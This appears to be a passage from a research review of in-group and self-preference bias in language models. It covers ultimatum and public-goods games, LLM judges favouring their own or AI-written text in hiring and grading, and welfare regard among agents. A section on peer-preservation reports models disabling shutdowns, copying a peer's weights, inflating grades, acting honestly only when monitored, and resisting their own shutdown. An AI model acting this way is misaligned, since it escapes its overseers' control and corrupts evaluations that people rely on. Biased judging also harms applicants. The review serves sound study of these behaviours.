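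A more serious problem is that the published prompts never identify the agents as AI systems. They describe everyone as a student, and each agent's profile describes a middle-school student of a given age. The experiment therefore compared rival students with rivals described as human, so it does not show that agents regard other AI systems as their own side, despite the paper's title. Readers normally assume that students are human, so stating that the rivals were human may have suggested to the model that this mattered for the task and that it was expected to choose fairly.

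When the researchers manipulated the agents' beliefs but still described the other group as human, the bias came back. This is some evidence against this simpler explanation, because it shows that the word "human" alone does not guarantee an even split. However, everything these agents believed about their counterparts came from text, so an agent that follows whatever its text implies would behave the same way as one with a norm that depends on belief.

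The design also can't separate favoritism from hostility, because it has no neutral baseline. A better experiment would tell agents that they are AI systems, include unaffiliated recipients, and put humans on both sides. If agents follow a norm of protecting humans, they should treat a human opponent fairly but still favor a human teammate over an AI opponent. If they instead see all humans as outsiders, a human teammate should gain little from being on the team.

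### Offers that a human can refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money and expects the same of the responder should offer almost nothing. People offer slightly more than 40% of the sum on average.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose splits of sums from $10 to $10,000. They told each model whether the responder was a person or another AI, and whether the model was playing on its own behalf or advising a person. The table, calculated from their regression results, shows how the share offered changed, in percentage points, when the responder was human:

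| Model | Playing on its own behalf | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | +32.5 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | +15.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −21.7 | +14.8 |

When playing on their own behalf, four of the six models offered more to humans than to other AIs. Of a $10 sum, GPT-5 mini offered about 7% to another AI and about 18% to a human. The larger Llama model offered the full sum to another AI and about 80% to a human. In the other role it offered humans more, so averaging its offers over both roles shows almost no effect of facing a human.

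These results do not establish a norm about humans either. People often reject low offers, so a proposer that wants the money should offer a person more than it offers a responder likely to accept anything. In a later abstract, Araujo and Uhlig report that the models, in their reasoning, attributed even very generous offers to the risk of rejection. Recipients in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not reject offers, so this explanation does not apply to the even splits there.

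### Expecting AI players to be more rational

An agent may also treat humans and AI systems differently because it expects them to play differently. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on a game in which every player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Players who assume that everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely guess 0.

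Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower when their opponents were AI models. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. People most often guess between 22 and 33, so 20 is a good guess against them. Changing the description from "other AI models" to "AI models like you" lowered the average guess by only about one point. Kim concludes that the models are self-aware and consider themselves the most rational players, but they could produce these results just by expecting AI players to reason further than people do. The results show no favoritism, since a lower guess gives the opponents nothing.

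Expectations like these can still lead to unfair treatment if a model keeps them despite contrary evidence. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, the models that preferred to bet on algorithms often did so even after seeing that the algorithm had done worse than the human expert.

### Playing against a copy

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they think they are playing against themselves. They used a public-goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally:

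*payoff = 10 − own contribution + (1.6 × total contributions) ÷ 2*

Each point contributed gives each of the two players 0.8 points. Both players do better if both contribute everything, but each can gain by keeping its own points.

The researchers told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. In the first two studies the second description was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Some prompts also told the model to prioritize collective welfare, and others told it to maximize its own payoff. The table shows how average contributions changed, in points per round, when models believed they were playing themselves and both had the same instruction:

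| Model | First prompt, collective | First prompt, selfish | Reworded prompt, collective | Reworded prompt, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, models that believed they were playing themselves contributed less under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one. If they were generally loyal to copies of themselves, they should have contributed more in both cases. Naming the opponent seems instead to have weakened the effect of the instruction.

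The second study reworded the prompt, stopped asking the models for reasoning and stopped reminding them each round whom they were playing. Most of the differences in the table shrank, and some changed direction. In the third study, four real copies of each model played together. Claude Sonnet 4, when given a collective instruction, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew its opponents were copies, the opposite of its earlier result. None of the three studies included a human opponent.

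Unlike other opponents, a copy of an agent will probably make the same decision as the agent. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated the effect of correlated decisions from the effect of being a copy. The seven leading models they studied cooperated just as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with theirs as with a copy whose decisions were. The models' apparent recognition of copies came from expecting their decisions to match.

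In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar another agent's decision-making was to their own, varying the figure from 0 to 100 percent. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does.

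Suppose an agent expects the other to match its choice to cooperate with probability *b*, and otherwise to defect. Its average payoff from cooperating is then:

*2 × b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b*

Each player gets 1 if both defect, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. This argument is controversial because neither player's choice causes the other's. Many game theorists would recommend defecting even against an exact copy.

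Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker in its reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level. In their reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Someone who saw only their choices could easily mistake this self-interest for loyalty to similar agents.

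Many of the models did not check whether the similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which do not predict how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

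Other details of the prompt can change cooperation as much as a partner's identity does. *More at Stake* (2026) gave five models either a selfish or a cooperative persona in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more when given the selfish persona. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative one. A difference in how models treat human and AI partners may therefore disappear when the prompt or payoffs change.

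Copies of a model can also coordinate without knowing they are copies. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name things such as a letter or a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as another player. Two copies agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the researchers rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

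Describing the other player as an identical copy or as "another person" noticeably changed the models' written reasoning but had little effect on their success. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they shared an identity helped models in games that reward matching choices. In games that require different choices, that knowledge could worsen the result by leading both copies to choose the same thing.

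## How models judge human work, AI work and their own

In the games above, experimenters told the agents who their counterparts were. A model that compares two job applications or two advertisements is usually given only the text, which may not show that a language model wrote one of them. Companies already use models to screen applicants, grade answers and recommend products, so even a modest preference for one kind of author could affect many people.

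### Choosing between human and AI descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer things that a model has described in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own descriptions of the same items. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each listing to a list of features, so the models had the seller's facts but not the wording. For the papers, the models read everything but the abstract, and for the films they had only the title and year.

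The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, both unlabeled. The prompts asked them to choose an item, not the better piece of writing. The product prompt, quoted in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, said that a client wanted a decision even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". Both descriptions covered the same product, so any consistent preference had to come from the text.

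Thirteen research assistants made the same choices for the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the item that a model had described:

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
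| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues used the human choices to separate bias from quality. If a model's prose were a sign of a better product, people should prefer it too. For products, people preferred the human-written descriptions, and the gap between their choices and the models' is too large to be chance. For papers, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. For films described by GPT-3.5, there was no gap between people and models.

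The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item. Unlike the models, they could also answer that they had no preference. In the earlier version of the paper, people chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions in 94 of 322 answers, or 29%, and expressed no preference in 42. Leaving out those 42 raises the figure to about 34%, still far below the models' 66%.

Order was another problem, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Llama chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film about as often. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders. This keeps the habit from favoring either author, but it also hides some of the preference. Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases it picks the AI-described item nine times out of ten. Its overall rate is then:

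*0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%*

So the true preference of some models may be stronger than the table suggests.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on the models of 2026.

### A shared taste for AI prose

The five models both wrote and judged, so the data can also show whether each preferred its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts and calculated:

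*own-model premium = rate of choosing model text over human text when the judge wrote it − the same rate when another model wrote it*

For products, the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In 4 of 15 cases, the judge that most favored a model's text was that same model, compared with 3 expected by chance. The analysis would probably have detected a premium of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

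All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. They chose GPT-3.5's over the human ones less often, between 55% and 76% of the time.

This does not establish that the models were favoring AI systems as a group. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that without labels, the preference may not depend on recognizing AI authorship. Laurito and colleagues themselves suggest that human writing sometimes contains signs of the author's class, ethnicity or nationality, and that models may mark it down for those. AI prose would then benefit from having no such signs.

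### When only the label changes

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) changed the authorship labels on texts while keeping the texts the same. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models judged which passage in a pair better matched the intended style.

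Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw labels that the researchers had swapped. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage:

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The measure of bias is the difference that swapping makes:

*label bias = rate with swapped labels − rate with correct labels*

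This was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Each of the 13 models was more biased than the human average.

The bias was about as large when the labels read "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", or "a human" and "an award-winning AI", as with the first labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4. This suggests that the judges weren't simply deferring to a famous author. In a second experiment, 14 models compared passages by each of the 14 with Queneau's, and the bias was 25.8 points.

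The models' reasons also changed with the labels. One exercise forbids the letter *e*. Queneau's translator obeyed the rule, but GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when they thought a human had written it, and GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human, 18% of the time instead of 39%. For a passage in Cockney dialect, the same change of label raised the models' preference for GPT-4's version from 23% to 90%. The models gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons are better evidence of how they defended the bias than of what caused it.

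Haverals and Martin suspect that the bias comes from training on text in which people disparage machine writing, and from later training to match human judgments. They did not test either explanation. Because every labeled pair used both "human" and "AI", their experiment also can't show whether the "human" label made models more likely to choose a passage or the "AI" label made them less likely to. Labeling one passage and leaving the other unlabeled would separate the two effects.

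### How both results can hold

Laurito and colleagues compared different texts without labeling their source, while Haverals and Martin kept the text fixed and changed the label. A model can prefer AI-written text when it is unlabeled and still rate a passage lower when it is labeled as AI-written. Similarly, the people in the second study slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels, but that preference disappeared when they saw who had written them.

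The models' preference for AI prose also depends on the material. When the texts were unlabeled, the models chose GPT-4's literary exercises over Queneau's about half the time, and its product descriptions over online sellers' nine times out of ten. The difference may be due to Queneau being a better writer than most online sellers.

Label effects also vary with the task. On factual questions, the models tested by Soffer and colleagues followed a majority labeled AI more often than one labeled human. Models can also favor AI as a topic. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%.

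Newer models may behave differently from those that Laurito and colleagues tested, because they are much better at telling human from AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was right only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. A model that recognizes AI prose can identify it without a label. If the model also has the bias that Haverals and Martin found, its preference for AI descriptions could shrink or even reverse. A simple test would be to add labels to the product descriptions and give them to current models.

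### Job applications

Job applicants and employers both use language models now, so a model may well screen text that it wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had several models write a new one from the rest. A model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, one of them its own, and picked the one it judged stronger.

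*self-preference = rate of choosing its own summary − rate of choosing the other*

Because the two rates add up to 100%, a self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own summary in 91% of pairs.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human ones. The researchers then adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five largest models still had a self-preference between 67% and 82%, compared with 28% for Mistral 7B and 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose their own summaries even when human readers thought the applicant's was better.

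The models' preference for their own summaries was much weaker when the alternatives came from other models. DeepSeek-V3 had a self-preference of 15.5% against Llama 3.3 and 12% against GPT-4o after the same adjustments. Llama 3.3 had little self-preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human readers to judge quality, none of the three models had a significant self-preference. Most of the apparent self-preference in the comparison with people is therefore probably the general preference for AI prose that Żatuchin found.

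Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Each run included a human and an AI summary for each of five candidates, and the model picked four of the ten summaries. A candidate who had used the same model as the employer was 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than one with a human summary. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation had no summaries by other models, so an applicant who used a different chatbot might have done nearly as well. People who write their own applications are most at risk. Polishing a human summary with the model also brought an advantage, though usually a smaller one.

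The researchers tried two remedies:

| Self-preference against human summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Told to ignore who wrote the text | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Most of the effect of the vote, which looks like the better remedy, would occur even if the two small models voted at random. They would agree half the time and decide the result without the large model, which would decide the other half. That alone would halve the self-preference, to 41% for GPT-4o. The two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, showed little or no self-preference, perhaps partly because they are poor at telling good summaries from bad ones. An employer who gave them two of three votes might therefore reduce bias but make worse decisions.

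### Whether more capable models are fairer

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, then train new systems on the grades. A judge that favors its own answers could distort this process. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with this sorting about 80% of the time.

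Each model then judged its own answer against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted only the pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had the model judge pairs of other models' answers and counted how often it chose a designated one both times:

*self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − baseline rate*

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422), which means it tended to choose the other model's answer. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no clear bias.

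Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. They also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers when the difference in quality was large. Of the 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time, six noticeably favored their own answers and four others' answers, while three were roughly neutral. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.135 in these 13 models and 0.084 in the seven weaker judges.

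The weaker judges were not necessarily fairer, though. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it. A model that judges by position can't show much self-preference on this measure.

The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a style, which Yang and colleagues wanted it to do. In a pair of other models' answers, either one may be the designated answer, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge is consistent. It therefore corrects only for judging by position. A model that likes long, bulleted answers and also writes them would still get a positive score.

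Models favored their own answers less when they chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the winner. In four models that had favored themselves, this method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller. Asking models to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

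Another measure suggests that real self-preference can grow with capability. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that votes for such an answer may be favoring itself, or may not know any better. To separate these, the researchers replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model:

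*true self-preference = probability of voting for its own bad answer − probability of voting for another model's bad answer*

On average, a judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The exceptions were mostly larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time on a set of general questions, and almost none of this was true self-preference. The 32-billion-parameter model, a better judge, did so only 22.3% of the time, but 11.9 percentage points remained after correcting for uncertainty.

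Models can also favor their own work in specialist subjects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models graded answers to medical questions, and all of them ranked their own answers more favorably than outside judges did. For seven of the eight, the bias remained even without a scoring guide.

### Whether this is group bias

At least four things could make a model prefer some texts over others:

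- **Shared style.** The text resembles what the model would write, so it seems familiar.
- **Real quality.** The text is better.
- **Recognition.** The model identifies the text as its own and favors it for that reason.
- **Attachment to a category.** The model favors authors because they are AI systems, or because they belong to its own family.

Only attachment to a category is group bias in the sense Tajfel studied. A judge's grade might also depend on what will happen to the author, as when a judge inflates a grade to save another model from being shut down. The next section covers such cases.

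Żatuchin's survey of earlier research suggests that style plays a large role in self-preference. In one study, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Another found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Several studies found that judges favor models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points, even when the judge's own answers are excluded. This could reflect loyalty to the family or a preference for familiar style, since models in the same family write alike.

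In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed prose style as a clue by using text that none of the models had written. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same 200 one-sentence story ideas, and each model repeatedly picked the 20 it considered most useful. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections were still distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind one about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

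Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than others', and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that used just two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

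The judges again showed a preference when selections were labeled. Chae and colleagues told them that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own, which averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for those labeled as another model's. The true source made no difference. Compared with the unlabeled ratings, the "own selection" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them.

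This is the clearest evidence that an authorship label alone can change a model's judgment in its own favor, and it includes a neutral baseline, which most of this research lacks. But the comparison was only between the model itself and other AI systems. A model may also defend a choice simply because the prompt says it made that choice, much as it tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers in a conversation.

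In the medical study, by contrast, self-preference fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer. A model's name may affect a judge less than the words "your own", or the judges' familiarity with their own style may already have produced most of the self-preference.

An experiment could separate the four explanations by changing the style, the label and the author independently:

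| Explanation | Rewrite both texts in one style | Swap the labels | Have another model imitate the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared style | Preference disappears | No change | Judge likes the imitation equally |
| Real quality | Preference remains | No change | Judge likes it only if the content is as good |
| Recognition | Preference disappears | Little change | Judge likes it only if it mistakes it for its own |
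| Attachment to a category | Preference remains | Preference follows the label | Judge likes it only under the favored label |

Style and recognition are the hardest explanations for a judge favoring its own writing to separate, because both depend on how the text reads. Researchers would also have to ask the judge who wrote each text, then check whether it favors its own writing only when it recognizes that writing as its own.

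*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) carries out part of this plan. It measures how a judge scores its own family's text under a neutral label and, separately, how an own-family label changes that score. The label's effect depended heavily on the document. Only 19% of the variation in label bias was stable across documents for the Claude judge, compared with about 60% for the judges from OpenAI and Google. Label bias that came from a stable attachment to a category should not vary so much between texts.

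Even if changing only the label from "AI" to "human" changed a judge's ratings, the cause might not be in-group favoritism, since the judge might reasonably expect the two kinds of author to differ in quality. Researchers could rule out that explanation by assigning the judge and the authors to arbitrary groups, like the Blue and Green ones that Soffer and colleagues used.

The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding authors' names would help against the prejudice that Haverals and Martin found, but not against a preference for a familiar style. To counter that preference, an employer or developer would need to rewrite the texts in a common style before judging them, or use judges that favor different styles.

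## Whether models protect other AI systems

Peer-preservation means acting against instructions to save another AI system from shutdown or deletion. In experiments on peer-preservation, a bad grade can lead to another AI system's shutdown, whereas in most of the grading experiments above it had no consequences for the text's author. Potter, Crispino and colleagues found peer-preservation in all eight leading models they tested (*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, 2026, ICML).

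Protecting another AI system is in-group favoritism only if the model would do less for a person or an ordinary program in the same position. The original experiments did not include that comparison, but a later replication compared how models treat AI systems and people.

### The shutdown scenarios

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments set at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The model under test, the critic, has a routine job that involves a second model, its peer. If the critic does the job as instructed, the company will shut the peer down or delete it. The instructions never mention protecting the peer.

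*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes six versions of the job. In four, the critic grades the peer on material that the researchers designed to deserve a failing grade. One of the four also gives the critic access to the shutdown settings, and another compares runs in which overseers seem to be watching with runs in which they don't. In the other two versions, the critic manages files on a server that the company is about to retire. The files include the peer's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and cannot run without.

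Potter and colleagues counted four kinds of misbehavior: inflating the peer's scores, interfering with its shutdown, behaving honestly only when apparently monitored, and copying the peer's weights to another server.

The critic also has a record of its past work with the peer, including a trust score out of 10. A trusted peer has a score of 9.5, a neutral one 5.2 and a hostile one 2.1. Depending on the run, the critic comes across the record in a company file, comes across it there and also reads about it in its instructions, or retrieves it from a memory summary.

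Google's models produced the most extreme results. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four behaviors and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when the researchers ran it in two programs that companies use to build agents, so the behavior also occurred outside the researchers' own test software.

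Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. The Slop, a news site, reports a refusal rate of 22.4% where the relationship with the peer was strongest. A model that refuses is still disobeying, but the person in charge knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

The rates for different behaviors are not directly comparable. The rates for interfering with a shutdown, copying weights and refusing are the share of runs in which the model did so, while the rates for inflating scores and for being honest only when monitored are differences from a baseline.

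Models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs with a peer and 1% without one. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models and found a similar rise, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. In their written reasoning, some models in the first study treated their own survival as a benefit to the peer. But mentioning a peer also turns a technical task into a story about a relationship, which could change a model's behavior even if the model has no concern for the peer.

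Researchers at Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models hardly resisted their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the prompts did draw attention to the relationship between the two models by including a score of how much they trusted each other, which few companies would keep.

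### Trusted and hostile peers

Models protected trusted peers more than hostile ones, but all seven models in an earlier version of the study protected hostile peers to some degree. The replication tested five of the models and also found that they protected peers more when they trusted them more, in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so a figure such as 99.7% may not hold for other versions.

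Models protected even hostile peers, which counts against the idea that they only repay past help, because a peer with a trust score of 2.1 has given little. Solidarity among AI systems would explain this, since people who are loyal to a group often defend members they dislike. But the result doesn't establish solidarity, because a model that is reluctant to harm anyone, or that grades leniently, would also spare a hostile peer.

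Solidarity cannot fully explain this protection, because models protect trusted peers more than hostile ones even though both are AI systems. In the terms used earlier for Chen's experiments, this difference resembles a history effect. The protection that hostile peers still receive could be a label effect, but only if models do not give the same protection to parties that are not AI systems.

Chen's agents gave almost nothing to insiders who had persecuted them, which seems to contradict the protection of hostile peers, but the choices were very different. To reward a persecutor, Chen's agents had to take points from themselves or an innocent outsider. The critic gives up nothing of its own to spare a hostile peer, and the peer would otherwise stop operating.

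### Everyday help between agents

Few agents will have to decide whether another system survives, but many will have smaller chances to help or harm one another at work. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how five models handle such chances: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.3. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider, for another system's own sake, whether one's actions will help or hurt it. They could measure only behavior that looks like such regard, because a model may also help another agent for other reasons, such as advancing a project they both work on.

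They built seven settings. In three, a coworker needs something the model controls: computing time, software-testing capacity or purchasing money. In the others, the model does one of the following:

- manages a subagent whose work attracts insults from an automated reviewer
- reads messages from a peer that is struggling with a mathematical proof
- monitors a conversation in which one agent abuses another
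- designs an experiment that might distress the model it studies

Each score is the rate of some helpful act. For the coworker settings, the researchers took this rate from the software's records. For the insulted subagent, they counted an episode as comforting only if all three judges found a comforting message. For the experiment designs, two Claude models checked the code for protections, such as a way for the studied model to quit, and a protection counted only if both found it. These judges could have favored code written by Claude, since models sometimes favor their own work when grading, but they did not see which model had written the code.

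The overall score is the plain average of nine such rates. Opus scored 38% and the other four between 27% and 32%. That average conceals large differences, as the three coworker settings show:

| Helpful act | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its own computing jobs given up | 18.7% | 16.4% | 23.0% | 17.5% | 33.9% |
| Sessions in which it gave testing capacity | 36% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 88% |
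| Sessions in which it gave money | 26% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

Opus was the least willing to give testing capacity but the most willing to give money. It comforted its insulted subagent in 69% of episodes, compared with 1% for Grok, yet Grok gave up the most computing jobs. A different set of nine measures could easily have changed the ranking, and one underlying trait probably does not explain all of them.

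Models also helped more in private than in public. Across all five models, managers comforted the subagent in 33% of episodes but filed a complaint about the reviewer in only 4.4%. The researchers had told the subagents that mistreatment affected them and that they should say so, so the managers were responding to distress that the subagents had been prompted to express.

### Favoring the same model family

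Opus showed regard for the welfare of Claude models 48% of the time, compared with 36% for other models. It favored Claude models in five of the seven settings, including all three that involved sharing with a coworker, although the gap in the monitoring setting disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini also favored its own family, mainly in how it treated subagents and struggling peers.

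Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest, possibly in part because Grok rarely asks for help. In the computing-time setting, Grok recipients asked in 23% of runs, while the other models asked in 86% to 100%. Most models gave Grok little.

Taken together, the five models showed no general preference for recipients of the same model. Matching pairs shared testing capacity in 83% of sessions and other pairs in 80%. The rates were 13.5% and 11.5% for money, and 37% and 32% for comforting a subagent. Models gave up fewer computing jobs to recipients of the same model, 16% compared with 23%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

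The best evidence of group bias is a variant of the purchasing experiment in which Cassel and colleagues changed the recipient's name. Two agents buy supplies for one department, and Opus controls the whole budget of $12,382. It needs $12,245 of that for the six items on its own list. The other agent has no money and needs $1,987 for its entire list. If Opus pays for that list, it must leave at least one of its own items unbought, so this is a costly allocation. The recipient was either Opus or GPT-5.5, and the researchers told the Opus buyer that it was one or the other, sometimes falsely. The table shows how often the buyer paid:

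| Recipient's actual model | Shown as Claude Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

The name made a difference of 25 to 44 percentage points, while the actual model made almost none, with overall rates of 37% for Opus recipients and 39% for GPT-5.5 recipients. So Opus was responding to the name rather than to the recipient's behavior.

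This label effect is larger than expected from Chen's costly games, where arbitrary team names had a modest effect and the newer Opus 5.5 split points evenly in live play. But a model's name carries more information than a color, so Opus might expect another Claude to be more honest or to spend the money more sensibly. Expected ability does not seem to be the reason, since Opus rated both models' capability at about 75 out of 100.

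Opus sometimes explained the choice in its reasoning. In a repeat of the experiment with Opus in both roles, it said in 10 of 40 sessions that the recipient's identity had influenced it, always toward giving. One summary described the two desks as "effectively run by copies of me". If an agent counts a copy as part of itself, paying for the copy's supplies is self-interest rather than altruism or group loyalty.

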